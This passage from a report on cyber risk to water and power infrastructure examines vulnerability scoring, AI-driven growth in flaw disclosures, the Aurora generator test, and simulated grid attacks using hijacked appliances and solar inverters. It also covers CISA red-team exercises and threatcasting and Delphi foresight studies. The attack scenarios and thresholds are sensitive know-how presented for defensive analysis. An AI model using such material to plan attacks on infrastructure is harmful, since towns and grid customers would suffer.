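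Owners may also have no patch to install. Rockwell says that a patch cannot fix CVE-2021-22681 and recommends other protections, some of which need newer software or extra hardware. Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Adds Rockwell Vulnerability to KEV Catalog* (2026) reports that CISA gave federal agencies until 26 March to apply the manufacturer's protections or stop using the product. The order doesn't bind a town, and a town can't stop using the controller on its only well unless it finds another way to run the pump.

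Many of the weaknesses that attackers used have no entry in the CVE list, so tools that rely on the list can't score them. The list covers flaws in products, whereas an unchanged factory password or a mobile network whose devices can all reach one another is usually a fault of the installation. Occasionally such a fault is listed after an attack, as happened in December 2023 with the factory password on Israeli-made PLCs that hackers had attacked that November. The US attackers of July 2026 mostly needed only a controller that anyone could reach over the internet, so a utility could have addressed every CVE on its list and still been exposed.

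Even when a vulnerability has a score, the score may measure the wrong harm. *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026) argues that CVSS is of limited use for OT because it describes effects on office computing, whereas one flaw in an industrial system can set off a chain of failures. The CVSS base score is also the same wherever the device is installed.

These objections apply much less to a utility's office computers, remote-access gateways and email servers, which are ordinary products that criminals attack every day. The intruders at the large Polish heating plant spent months in the office network. It is sensible to fix the flaws in these systems that attackers are most likely to use, but doing so wouldn't have stopped every attack. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 depended mainly on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and the companies' own control software.

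### Flaws that nobody has published

All of these tools cover only known flaws. If an attacker finds a flaw in a PLC and keeps it secret, it has no CVE entry, scores or catalogue listing until somebody notices an attack or finds the same flaw. Some public flaws are missing too. Empirical Security found that on 5 October 2026 at least 1,983 CVE identifiers had appeared in public, some with attack code available, but had no record in the CVE list, so software that reads the list misses them.

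Language models can read reports that have no CVE identifier, but *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that they struggled with emerging threats unlike those they had seen before. EPSS has the same difficulty using the past to predict something new. The study tested GPT-5 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the size of the weakness may have changed.

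### More flaws and thinner records

During 2026, software makers began using AI to search their own products for flaws, and the CVE list grew quickly. Microsoft set a monthly record in June with 206 vulnerabilities, CyberScoop (2026) reported. In September it published 974, two of which attackers were already using, according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released*. Later in the autumn it published 1,408 in one day, more than it had published in all of 2025. By Empirical Security's count, disclosures across all products more than tripled during the year. FIRST had forecast about 66,000 for 2026, up from 48,185 in 2025, but the actual growth quickly exceeded that.

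Exploitation has grown more slowly than the list of known vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in that half-year. Most of the new entries are therefore flaws that defenders found first. This helps products that update themselves, but it makes the important entries harder to pick out. A utility that can fix only a set number of flaws now has to choose a smaller share of the list. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 group, cutting the selection from 5% to 1% halved the number of exploited flaws that EPSS caught, from 16 to 8.

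The growth is also straining the databases. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 they have added details only to priority entries, and they no longer routinely give their own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. They moved the backlog of entries from before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled".

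More of the severity scores will therefore come from submitters, who are often the products' own makers. In the 2025 group, sources other than NIST already supplied about 76% of the scores, and without them the CVSS selection would have caught one vulnerability that was later listed, instead of five. EPSS is partly protected because, since version 4, its developers have used data from the CVE list itself to fill gaps in NIST's data. Its inputs still include CVSS ratings and written descriptions, so poor entries could weaken its predictions too.

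Attackers can use AI as well, and the scores are based on years when people had to write most attack code by hand. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a complaint that Microsoft's index of how easily attackers could exploit a flaw is "centered around humans, not AI tools". If AI makes attacks easier to develop, attackers may start using flaws that were once too much trouble, and a scoring model trained on older attacks would rate those flaws too low until its sensors had recorded enough new ones. Empirical Security's published test of version 5 used data from 4 May, before the largest releases of the year, so the model may now be more or less accurate than its score of 0.633 suggests.

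## Demonstrations, simulations and authorised attacks

Scoring models learn from attacks that sensors have already recorded. To study an attack that nobody has carried out, researchers have to stage it themselves, on a machine they own, in a computer model, or against an organisation that has asked them to.

### The Aurora test

The best-known staged attack is the Aurora test of 2007, in which engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by remote command. They ran it for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to check whether a weakness in control systems could cause physical damage. The generator was a $1 million machine from Alaska's power grid, according to an Associated Press report from that year carried by SecurityInfoWatch. It weighed 27 tons, and DHS spent about $2.8 million on the test, according to Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried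 about critical infrastructure flaw* (2014). The engineers paused several times to inspect the damage and keep people safe, but the generator was still wrecked in three minutes. Dale Peterson, a control-systems security specialist, found a weekly government report that dates the test to 4 March 2007, apparently under the name Pandora.

The test showed that commands alone could wreck a large machine. Because the engineers were attacking their own equipment, it could not show whether an outsider would be able to reach the controls of a working power station, or would want to. Officials said in 2007 that they had no evidence of hackers damaging a US utility in this way, but added that utilities monitored these systems so little that a break-in would leave few traces.

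Peterson told Computerworld in 2014 that utilities had done little about the weakness since the Aurora demonstration seven years earlier. He argued that either Aurora was an expensive demonstration with hyped results, or it had revealed a serious vulnerability that was still open. Alternatively, the weakness may have been real, but attackers had little reason to use it because easier methods were available. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 opened circuit breakers with the power companies' own software.

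### A botnet of air conditioners

Nobody can repeat such a test on a national grid, because millions of people rely on it. Researchers use computer models instead, and the results depend on the inputs.

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) were among the first to calculate how a power grid would respond if an attacker hijacked many high-wattage home appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switched them all on or off together. The attacker would not need access to the power companies' control systems, which are much better protected than home appliances. In 2016, the Mirai botnet had taken over about 600,000 cameras and other small devices, and experts in a foresight exercise had described misbehaving appliances.

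The danger comes from upsetting the balance between supply and demand. The generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 hertz in North America. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls normally raise output within seconds. If the frequency falls too far before the controls can respond, generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage. This reduces supply further and can cause a blackout. Extra demand can also overload power lines. When an overloaded line switches off, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload as well. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

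Soltan and colleagues simulated attacks that use hacked appliances to raise electricity demand suddenly. In a small model based on the grid of the western United States, a 30% rise made every generator disconnect. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of only 1% set off a cascade that cut off 86% of demand. They estimated that this 1% rise would take about 210,000 air conditioners, roughly a third as many devices as the Mirai botnet contained. They also found that a 5% rise at peak times could increase the cost of generating power by 20%, so an attacker might use one to benefit a company that sells reserve power.

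### The same question with the grid's protections included

*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) examined the same question using a detailed model of a real regional grid in North America. The model had more than 5,000 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect), compared with nine in the small western model.

| Study | Sudden rise in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result in the model |
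|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues (Poland) | 1% | about 210,000 | Cascade cuts off 86% of demand |
| Huang and colleagues | 1% | over 800,000 | No protection has to act |
| Huang and colleagues | 10% | over 8 million | Automatic cut of 5% of demand, then stable |
| Soltan and colleagues (nine buses) | 30% | about 90,000 | Every generator disconnects |
| Huang and colleagues | 30% | about 24 million | Grid splits into separate regions, with large automatic cuts but no total blackout |

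Much of the difference comes from under-frequency load shedding, which automatically cuts off preselected blocks of customers when the frequency falls to a set level, sparing places such as hospitals. It acts before the frequency is low enough for generators to disconnect, so demand falls and the generators keep running. Soltan and colleagues left this protection out of their frequency simulation.

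Relays also protect power lines by switching off an overloaded line after a delay, which is longer for smaller overloads. Huang and colleagues modelled this delay using manufacturers' data. A model that removes every overloaded line immediately makes a cascade look easier to start, because in a real grid load shedding may clear the overload before the relay acts. In their simulation of the 10% rise, load shedding did clear the overload first.

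The Polish result surprised Huang and colleagues because it conflicts with the N-1 criterion, an ordinary rule of grid operation that requires operators to be able to keep supplying customers after losing any single component, such as a power station or a line. To meet it, Texas holds at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units stop together, and 1% of the state's peak demand is only about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues concluded from the result that the Polish model did not meet the criterion. They did not inspect the model, but a grid that collapses when demand rises by 1% would probably not survive its ordinary breakdowns either.

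The size of the grid also matters. The same 30% rise in demand takes about 270 times as many air conditioners in the regional model as in the nine-bus one. If every device in the Mirai botnet had been a one-kilowatt air conditioner, its operators would have controlled about 0.7% of demand in Huang and colleagues' model, less than the 1% rise that had no effect.

The rebuttal is only partly reassuring. In the 10% case the protections cut off about 4,100 megawatts. At three kilowatts a home, that would be well over a million homes, compared with about 225,000 customers who lost power in the 2015 attack in Ukraine. This is still far better than a total blackout, after which engineers need days to restart the grid. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the attack was spread evenly, that operators followed the N-1 criterion and that the protective equipment worked. They acknowledge that some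 real blackouts began because a misconfigured protection device failed to act.

### Chargers, batteries and solar inverters

*MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), which shares an author with the rebuttal it answers, argues that an attacker who knew the grid and its current state well could do more harm than one who acted blindly. If so, the 2019 rebuttal is reassuring mainly about attackers without that knowledge. Goodridge, Lakshminarayana and Zocca (2023), in *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids*, treated damaging attacks as rare events, because grids that meet the N-1 criterion withstand most changes in demand. They needed a special sampling method to find the few that cause failures. The two findings are compatible, because an attacker who doesn't choose at random may still find one of these rare attacks.

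Later researchers have used more realistic grids. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, adapted a model that Great Britain's grid operator publishes. When a simulated attack pushed the frequency low enough, automatically disconnecting 5% of demand steadied it, as in Huang and colleagues' model. With large batteries that respond within about a second, the grid could absorb more sudden demand before reaching that point. Such batteries are becoming more important because wind and solar farms do less than conventional power stations to slow a fall in frequency. The UK plans cybersecurity rules for organisations that control large loads, such as firms that run electric-car chargers, and simulations like this can help the government decide which firms are big enough to regulate.

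Solar power raises the same problem on the supply side. Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the form that the grid uses, and many connect to the internet so that owners and installers can monitor them. Most earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a huge number of devices. Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, first measured how many devices an attacker could reach. They found more than 66,000 exposed solar devices in over 150 countries and linked at least 11,826 of them, about 18%, to known vulnerabilities. They then simulated the worst attack possible using the vulnerable devices on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The simulated effects ranged from poor-quality power to damaged equipment and outages. They argue that an attacker would need far fewer inverters than appliances because inverters feed power directly into the grid.

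Raymaker and colleagues present the harm as an upper bound. The simulated attacker takes over every vulnerable device on the island and uses them in the most damaging way, and the simulated grid is a research model rather than the utility's own. Oahu also has no neighbouring grid to draw power from. The real attackers in Poland in December 2025 did much less, and the wind and solar farms they hit kept generating. Raymaker and colleagues cite an estimate that a broader attack there could have removed over a gigawatt at once, and warn that such a loss at peak demand could have destabilised the Polish grid. CERT Polska, however, judged that the grid could have coped with losing all 30 farms that were hit.

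An attacker might also go through a manufacturer. SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025) introduces a risk assessment that the trade association commissioned from the consultancy DNV. Euronews (2025) reports its main findings, which are that hijacking 3 gigawatts of solar capacity could seriously affect Europe's grid and that more than a dozen manufacturers control significantly more than that. A break-in at one of these companies could matter more than weak passwords on thousands of rooftop systems. DNV recommends that control of rooftop systems stay in the EU or in places with equivalent security.

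### Possible and likely

A demonstration helps an analyst estimate how likely an attempted attack is to do harm under test conditions, but it gives almost no evidence about whether anyone will attempt one. In the invented example of the pumping station, the chance of a damaging attack in a year was 1 in 100, based on a 1 in 20 chance of an attempt and a 1 in 5 chance that an attempt would succeed. If a researcher showed that half of all attempts would succeed, the estimate would rise to 1 in 40. It would still depend on the assumed chance of an attempt, which no experiment on a pump can measure.

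Few or no attempts at the appliance attack have been recorded. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (2023) reports no known cyberattack that had caused a large change in electricity demand. Sudden changes in demand are common, however. When England beat Germany at the Euro 2020 football championship, demand in Britain jumped by about 1 gigawatt at half-time and about 1.6 gigawatts after the match. The grid operator knew when the match would end, but would have no such notice of an attack.

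Whether an attack is likely, and not just possible, matters most when somebody has to pay for protection. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (Soltan and colleagues, 2019) describes ways to run generators so that no line overloads even if an attacker changes demand by up to 8%. On a standard test grid modelled on New England, this raised operating costs by at most 2% or 6%, depending on the method. A real operator would pay this extra cost all the time to protect against an attack that may never happen. Load shedding and fast batteries are easier to justify because grids need them for ordinary failures.

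### Authorised attacks on live organisations

These simulations assume that the attacker already controls the devices. An organisation can test whether an intruder could gain that control by inviting a red team, a group that attacks it with permission using real attackers' methods. CISA has a red team that tests organisations on request, but it rarely publishes the results.

In August 2026 CISA published a report on two authorised test attacks, which it ran at the same time with nearly identical methods. The targets, which it did not name, were a water and wastewater utility and a government organisation. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that both tests began with deceptive emails to staff. At the government organisation, the team took over several computers, gained high-level access to the network and moved on to sensitive business systems and cloud accounts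 without anyone stopping it.

The organisation's security software had detected the team's activity. The team got into the security staff's email and could see the alerts arriving. But the software rated those alerts low or medium severity, and they were lost among thousands of false alarms, some with higher ratings. CISA also blamed divisions between departments. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from the water sector's information-sharing centre, adds that staff were unsure who had authority to act.

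At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and security staff isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To test the defences against an intruder who got past that point, the utility's own contacts gave the test team a computer with the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. The team went on to reach business systems, cloud accounts and a guarded server at the edge of the control network. Staff then detected the team again and cut off the server.

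It is generous to say that the utility passed. WaterISAC notes that the team eventually gained full control of the network in both organisations. At the utility, it could reach every employee's cloud email, some passwords were stored in readable text, and some accounts needed only a password. Still, the utility kept the team out of its control network, which matters more because a town can manage without email for much longer than without its pumps.

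WaterISAC credits the utility's success to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. This is plausible, but a comparison of two organisations can't show that water utilities are better defended than government bodies. A utility that volunteers for a test and has staff who respond within two minutes is probably unlike most of the small systems attacked in July 2026. The red team also came in by email, whereas the July attackers often connected straight to exposed controllers. That route doesn't depend on an employee clicking on anything, and there may be no security software to raise an alert.

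Earlier tests went worse for the defenders. CISA (2023) reported that its team kept lasting access to the network of a large infrastructure organisation with mature security, and moved between geographically separate sites. CISA (2024) described a test in which the team reached an operator screen for physical equipment. These cases show that staff can miss an intruder even when the security programme is good. They are too few, and the organisations too self-selected, to show how often intruders succeed. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reports that CISA is cutting back services that support critical infrastructure, so there may be fewer tests in future.

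Red teams working on live systems normally stop before they cause harm. They can show that an intruder could reach a pump's operator screen, but not what would happen to the town's water if the intruder used it. To find that out, an engineer would need a test like Aurora on spare equipment, or a model of the whole system.

### Whether to publish

Some of what researchers learn from staged attacks would also help real attackers. According to the 2007 Associated Press report, researchers may tip off attackers if they publish before defenders can protect themselves, but if they wait too long, utilities and their customers stay unprotected without knowing it.

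DHS tried to keep the Aurora test quiet and failed twice. Days after the laboratory made the video, a DHS employee described the threat without permission at invitation-only meetings in Atlanta, where researchers and equipment makers also saw the video. The government then urged the researchers to say nothing, because it feared details would reach terrorists or hostile governments before manufacturers could fix the problem. News organisations obtained the video later that year. In 2014 DHS accidentally released 840 pages that included details of the test when answering a request about "Operation Aurora", an unrelated series of attacks on Google and other companies.

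Accounts conflict on what the secrecy achieved. According to the 2007 report, the flaw had been quietly fixed and manufacturers had urged utilities to take protective measures. Joseph Weiss, a control-systems consultant, told Computerworld in 2014 that only two utilities were installing a fix. Both accounts could be true if manufacturers offered a fix and most utilities never installed it. In that case, neither seven years of official secrecy nor a video on national television led most utilities to install it.

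Weiss also pointed out that the released files showed everybody, including potential attackers, that the weakness affected other industries besides electricity. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that the files also gave the locations of sensitive infrastructure. A refinery needs to know that a weakness affects refineries, but it gains nothing from a list of other companies' vulnerable sites. Separating the two kinds of information before publication could settle much of the dispute, but that is hard when the release is an accident.

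The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and publishes once a fix is ready or an agreed deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. Without a deadline, a manufacturer might do nothing, and somebody else might find the flaw in the meantime. Three teams independently found the flaw that Rockwell Automation disclosed in 2021, so an attacker might have found it too.

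This arrangement works best when a product has one manufacturer that can issue a patch and owners who install it quickly. Rockwell's flaw has no patch, and even when a patch exists, a utility may have to wait for a planned outage to install it. With home appliances there is no single manufacturer to tell, because the weakness lies partly in products from many companies and partly in how operators run the grid. Soltan and colleagues at Princeton presented their work at an open conference, along with outlines of possible defences. Within about a year, the Princeton team had published its defences in detail, and Huang and colleagues had published a more realistic estimate of the danger. Critics of publication can point out that the debate also led to MaDIoT 2.0, which describes a stronger attack as well as defences against it.

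US agencies faced a similar choice in April 2026, when they warned that hackers were disrupting exposed programmable logic controllers (PLCs). One group had been breaking into such controllers since 2023 and so learned little from the warning, but the warning may have given other attackers the idea. A small utility was unlikely to hear of the danger any other way if its contractor had fitted a modem without telling anyone.

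## Expert foresight exercises and how they turned out

Researchers can stage an attack only after somebody has thought of it. For technology that is still years away, government agencies bring experts together and ask them to imagine how people might misuse it. These foresight exercises produce stories, lists and rankings, and several are now old enough to compare with what has happened since.

### How threatcasting works

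In August 2016 the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, gathered 25 people for two days to describe the cyber threats of 2026. The workshop used threatcasting, a method in which a mixed group imagines threats about ten years ahead and then works out what to do about them now. Johnson's *A Widening Attack Plain* gives a full account of the workshop. Thirteen participants worked for the institute. The others included people from universities, a bank, an insurer and the New York police, and someone who had written *X-Men* comics, but nobody from a power or water company.

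The group began with talks by a psychologist, a supply-chain specialist, a terrorism researcher and others, and with a set of published scenarios for 2020. The supply-chain specialist warned that the weak point is often a small firm at the edge of the supply chain, as when thieves got into the retailer Target's network through its heating and air-conditioning contractor.

Seven teams then rolled dice to pick one idea from each of the seven inputs. Each team turned its ideas into a story about one person in one place whose life a cyberattack disrupts. Rolling dice can give teams combinations they would never have chosen, and focusing on a single character requires them to specify who gets hurt and what that person would notice. However, there is no particular reason to think a combination chosen by dice is likely.

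The next step was backcasting, in which a team starts from the imagined future and works back to the present. The teams listed "gates", actions the Army could take or encourage, and "flags", events outside its control that would suggest that future was getting closer. They also set milestones for four and eight years ahead. For the town's pumping station, the imagined future might be that all thirty-one towns sharing a contractor lose water for a week in 2036. One gate would be to make the contractor use a different password for each town, and one flag would be an attack on a similar contractor elsewhere.

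The workshop produced fourteen stories, which the organisers grouped into two main threats. "War on Reality" meant feeding false data to automated systems. "Efficiency is Easy to Hack" meant that systems built to cut costs have little slack, so an attacker who knows what a system is designed to maximise can exploit that goal to attack it.

### The refrigerators of 2025

One scenario is set in New York in 2025. Terrorists backed by a fictional country rent a botnet of millions of smart refrigerators, which all order milk at once. Automated delivery systems prioritize the milk and hold back other freight, including spare parts for the port's broken radiation scanners. A dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, gets through in a container and kills many people near the port.

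The imagined botnet had a real counterpart within weeks of the workshop, when the Mirai botnet of cameras and routers overwhelmed the company Dyn. The participants had foreseen that an attacker could do harm with a huge number of badly protected household devices that the victim did not own, but they placed the attack nine years too late. They were also wrong about the culprits, whom they had imagined as state-backed terrorists. The person who pleaded guilty in 2020 over the attack had been a minor when it happened. The participants misjudged the effect too, as the attack made some large websites unavailable for a few hours.

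The Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* came out in February 2017, four months after the attack on Dyn. Someone edited it after the workshop, because its list of flags cites a news story from 30 December 2016. Its idea of attacking through connected devices probably predates Mirai. A worksheet from the workshop mentions attackers who go through a refrigerator to reach something else, and it treats the US presidential election of 8 November 2016 as still to come. The idea wasn't a great leap, though, since researchers had counted more than half a million devices with factory passwords six years earlier.

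The rest of the story has not happened. As of December 2026, there is no record of a cyberattack helping terrorists kill large numbers of people, or of anyone setting off a dirty bomb in a city. Each added step makes a story less likely to come true, although the extra detail can make it more convincing.

Some readers took the story as a forecast. *Threatcasting 2026* (Enderle, 2017), a technology analyst's column, put the toll at around two million people, based on the population of Manhattan. In the story, though, the bomb explodes too early, near the port in Brooklyn, and misses its target. Johnson's summary may have caused the confusion by placing the attack in Manhattan. Johnson also writes that "no single future is correct" and that the value lies in what the stories have in common.

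### The workshop's broader claims

The workshop's common theme was that hackers would increasingly combine digital and physical attacks. Russia did this in Ukraine with the satellite attack at the start of its 2022 invasion, and again that October, when its hackers cut power in part of the country as missiles struck other infrastructure. But Russia had already combined hacking with military force when it invaded Georgia in 2008, so participants foresaw the growth of an existing practice.

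Another story cannot be scored yet because it is set at the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. In it, terrorists damage important internet routers so badly that engineers must replace them, and set off bombs in the city at the same time. The router attack has become easier to believe since October 2023, when malware permanently disabled more than 600,000 home and small-office routers belonging to customers of one US internet provider.

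The claim about efficiency fits the American water attacks of July 2026 well. Utilities had installed cellular modems and were sharing contractors to save staff time and long drives, and both practices probably helped the attackers reach many towns at once. However, Johnson said that the energy grid and water systems had better precautions than neglected supply-chain systems, which a water engineer at the exercise might have corrected.

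The flags are easier to check than the stories, because many of them name a definite event.

| Flag | What happened |
|---|---|
| The US cancels the NAFTA and TPP trade agreements | It left TPP in January 2017 and replaced NAFTA in 2020 |
| The US reverses its net neutrality policy | Its regulator did so in December 2017, restored the rules in 2024, and lost them in court in 2025 |
| Global recession | 2020 |
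| The EU abolishes its privacy laws | A stronger law took effect in 2018 |
| A "Cyber 9-11" | None on record |

Several flags came true, but this is little evidence about the threats they were meant to signal. The 2020 recession, for example, came from a pandemic and gave no reason to think terrorists were closer to hijacking refrigerators. A flag is informative only if it is more likely to appear when the feared future is approaching than when it isn't. A global recession is a poor flag because most decades include one or something close to it. Johnson also describes flags as events that nobody can undo, but the history of the net neutrality rules is a counterexample.

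### ENISA's list for 2030

In 2022 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used a version of threatcasting to compile a list of threats for 2030. *Identifying Emerging Cyber Security Threats and Challenges for 2030* (Mattioli, Malatras et al., 2023) describes the process. Between March and August, experts in politics, economics, society, technology, law and the environment discussed trends and chose the most important, which the organisers combined into five scenarios. Small groups of cybersecurity experts each invented characters within a scenario and wrote a short science fiction story. They then took the attacker's side and asked who might want to do harm and what weaknesses they would find.

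The exercise produced a list of 21 threats, which the experts scored for likelihood, impact and novelty. Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that many of the threats were already relevant in 2022.

ENISA updated the list with a Delphi survey, a method the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Researchers question experts separately, show them an anonymous summary of the answers, and question them again, so experts can change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior or talks most. ENISA used a real-time version, in which experts logged in to a website over about two weeks. It invited 33 experts, of whom 24 took part and 13 were highly active (Mattioli and Malatras, *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030*, 2024). Ten people then met online to review the trends and scenarios.

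Each threat's score is its impact multiplied by its likelihood, both rated up to 5. The first-edition scores below come from the earlier ratings that Mattioli and Malatras reprint.

| Threat | First edition: place (score) | Update: place (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised software dependencies | 1 (25) | 1 (17.7) |
| Skill shortages | 8 (16) | 2 (17.2) |
| Human error and old equipment in physical systems | 4 (20) | 3 (16.7) |
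| Unpatched and out-of-date systems | outside top ten | 4 (16.2) |
| Cross-border IT providers as a single point of failure | 9 (15) | 6 (15.1) |
| Disinformation campaigns | 2 (20) | 7 (14.4) |
| Abuse of AI | 10 (12) | 9 (13.2) |
| Poorly understood space infrastructure | 6 (16) | 11 (12.5) |
| AI-enhanced cyberattacks | outside top ten | 16 (9.8) |
| Attacks using quantum computers | outside top ten | 19 (7.3) |

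### What moved, and why

In ENISA's update, the skills shortage rose from eighth place to second, mainly because the scores of the threats above it fell. Its own score rose only from 16 to 17.2, although ENISA announced the update under the headline *Skills shortage and unpatched systems soar to high-ranking 2030 cyber threats*. On impact and likelihood alone, the skills shortage had already tied for fifth in the first edition.

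The lower ratings may not mean that anyone had become less worried. The first edition gave each threat a whole-number rating, whereas the second averaged the answers of up to 24 people. An average reaches 5 only if everyone answers 5, and every threat rated 5 in the first edition scored lower in the second. Mattioli and Malatras suggest that the lower score for software dependencies may reflect better security, but the change in method could also explain it.

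The order at the top is also uncertain. The experts' ratings for the likelihood of compromised software dependencies had a standard deviation of 0.72. If the 24 experts were a random sample, the standard error of their average rating would be 0.72 ÷ √24 ≈ 0.15. Multiplying that by the impact rating of 4.21 gives an uncertainty of about 0.6 points in the overall score, slightly more than the 0.5-point gap between first and second place.

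Mattioli and Malatras also misread one of their own results. They write that the impact of relying on cross-border IT providers had increased, but the experts lowered that risk's impact rating from 5 to 4.14 and raised its likelihood rating from 3 to 3.65.

The list is still useful. Its third item, human error and old equipment, fairly describes what attackers exploited in Poland in December 2025 and at American water utilities in 2026. The worry about IT providers also came true, although by accident, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

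However, the categories are broad enough to fit most incidents afterwards. An analyst could file the attack on the smaller Polish heating plant under human error, because somebody had misconfigured its private mobile network, but that category would not have led the plant's engineers to check the network beforehand. The list can fail a test like this only if something important happens that fits none of its 21 entries.

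### The xz Utils backdoor

The clearest match between forecast and event came two days after ENISA published the executive summary of the update on 27 March 2024. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, announced that someone had hidden a backdoor, a secret way in, in xz Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Freund had been investigating why remote logins to a test machine took half a second longer than they should. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years and become one of its trusted maintainers. The backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux, so few working servers were affected.

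ENISA's *Foresight 2030 Threats* (2024) illustrates its top threat with state-sponsored actors who put a backdoor into a popular open-source library, an example the first edition had used a year earlier. It was published in March 2024, the month a real backdoor was discovered in the open-source library XZ Utils. ENISA was right about the method and possibly about state involvement, because many researchers suspect a state was behind "Jia Tan", the pseudonymous maintainer who inserted the backdoor.

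ENISA's example was hardly new, since this kind of attack was already under way. In 2018 a stranger who had volunteered to take over a popular JavaScript library called event-stream added code to steal bitcoin. Mattioli and colleagues themselves cite the SolarWinds case of 2020, in which spies reached many organisations through one company's software. Jia Tan was already working on xz Utils when the first edition came out. The example did not name a library or a date that could have helped anyone look for the xz backdoor, which Freund found by investigating a small delay.

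### AI in sixteenth place

ENISA's experts were less successful with AI. They ranked AI-enhanced attacks sixteenth, with average scores of 3.07 for impact and 3.19 for likelihood. The US company Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Between them, the account holders had used AI for all 14 tactics in MITRE's general catalogue of attackers' behaviour, from scouting a target to doing the final damage.

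Anthropic's study covered only accounts that used AI and that it had detailed records of, so it can't show what share of attacks involves AI. It does show that attackers were using AI widely well before 2030. ENISA's ratings had no probabilities attached, so nobody can say exactly how wrong the 3.19 rating was, but sixteenth place, below tampering with deepfake detection software, looks too low.

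The experts agreed closely about this threat, with a standard deviation of 0.54 in their likelihood ratings, among the lowest that Mattioli and Malatras mention. But a Delphi survey encourages agreement, which can come from shared assumptions as easily as from good evidence. These experts answered in autumn 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and some of their beliefs about AI were soon out of date.

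One participant objected to the whole procedure, arguing that rating the likelihood of current threats makes people less able to notice threats from outside their frame of reference, and that the survey itself was an example. The expert recommended adding methods that make people question how they have framed the problem. The AI result partly supports this objection, although the survey listed AI-enhanced attacks and the experts ranked them low.

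### A Delphi study of British infrastructure

A more careful Delphi study, by Weir, Loureiro-Koechlin and colleagues (2025) in *The Human Factor*, looked further ahead, to 2040. It recruited 22 experts whose jobs involve anticipating changes in software, cybersecurity and essential services. Seventeen worked in the UK.

From January to March 2024 the researchers interviewed each expert for about an hour. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and agreed on 49 themes, including 19 risks and 15 ways to reduce them. They sent all the experts a short statement of each theme. From April to June the experts rated their agreement with each statement, chose their top five risks and remedies, and explained any disagreement in a second interview. The researchers kept the nine risks and eight remedies with the most support, and rewrote the statements to reflect 288 comments.

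One statement predicted that minor faults in connected systems would sometimes spread to vital systems. Twelve experts agreed strongly, six agreed somewhat and two disagreed somewhat. Some pointed out that such failures already happen and that engineers can limit them by isolating systems. The revised version attributes these failures to the growing use of connected devices and adds that the weak points will be hard to find in advance.

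The experts' main worry was a poor response to accidents or attacks. They expected untrained staff, bad data and a lack of shared information to turn manageable incidents into major ones. Attacks that exploit people ranked second, and disruption caused by badly designed systems, even when everybody acts in good faith, ranked fifth. They wanted organisations to assume that some attacks will succeed and to prepare with spare equipment, practised staff and systems that fail gradually.

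Events since then support them. Stored water and manual controls limited the harm in July 2026, and the results of CISA's two authorised attacks depended largely on how quickly staff reacted. The experts also listed failures shared by many sites with the same technology, similar to what happened when attackers found similar networks at one American utility after another. However, that risk ranked last of the nine, and direct attacks on operational technology ranked seventh.

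Weir and colleagues had expected AI to dominate the answers, partly because it was so much in the news. Their interview script included trends from an earlier project, two of them about AI. But only AI-written deception, such as fraudulent emails, reached the final nine, in eighth place. Most of the experts seemed to think that research and regulation would deal with the other dangers of AI. Weir and colleagues add that nobody suggested the concern about AI was understated, and that the experts took existing work on it for granted.

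The experts gave low priority to AI that finds software flaws, which became common within two years. Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws found this way, so the low ranking may still prove a reasonable judgement about major incidents. Two panels in 2023 and 2024 played down AI, but their findings shouldn't be counted as independent, because both drew on security specialists who had read much of the same research.

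Weir and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting participants by personal referral may have narrowed the range of views. The participants came from eight of the UK's thirteen infrastructure sectors, plus the internet. None came from the water sector, which was also unrepresented at West Point in 2016.

### Preparation, not prediction

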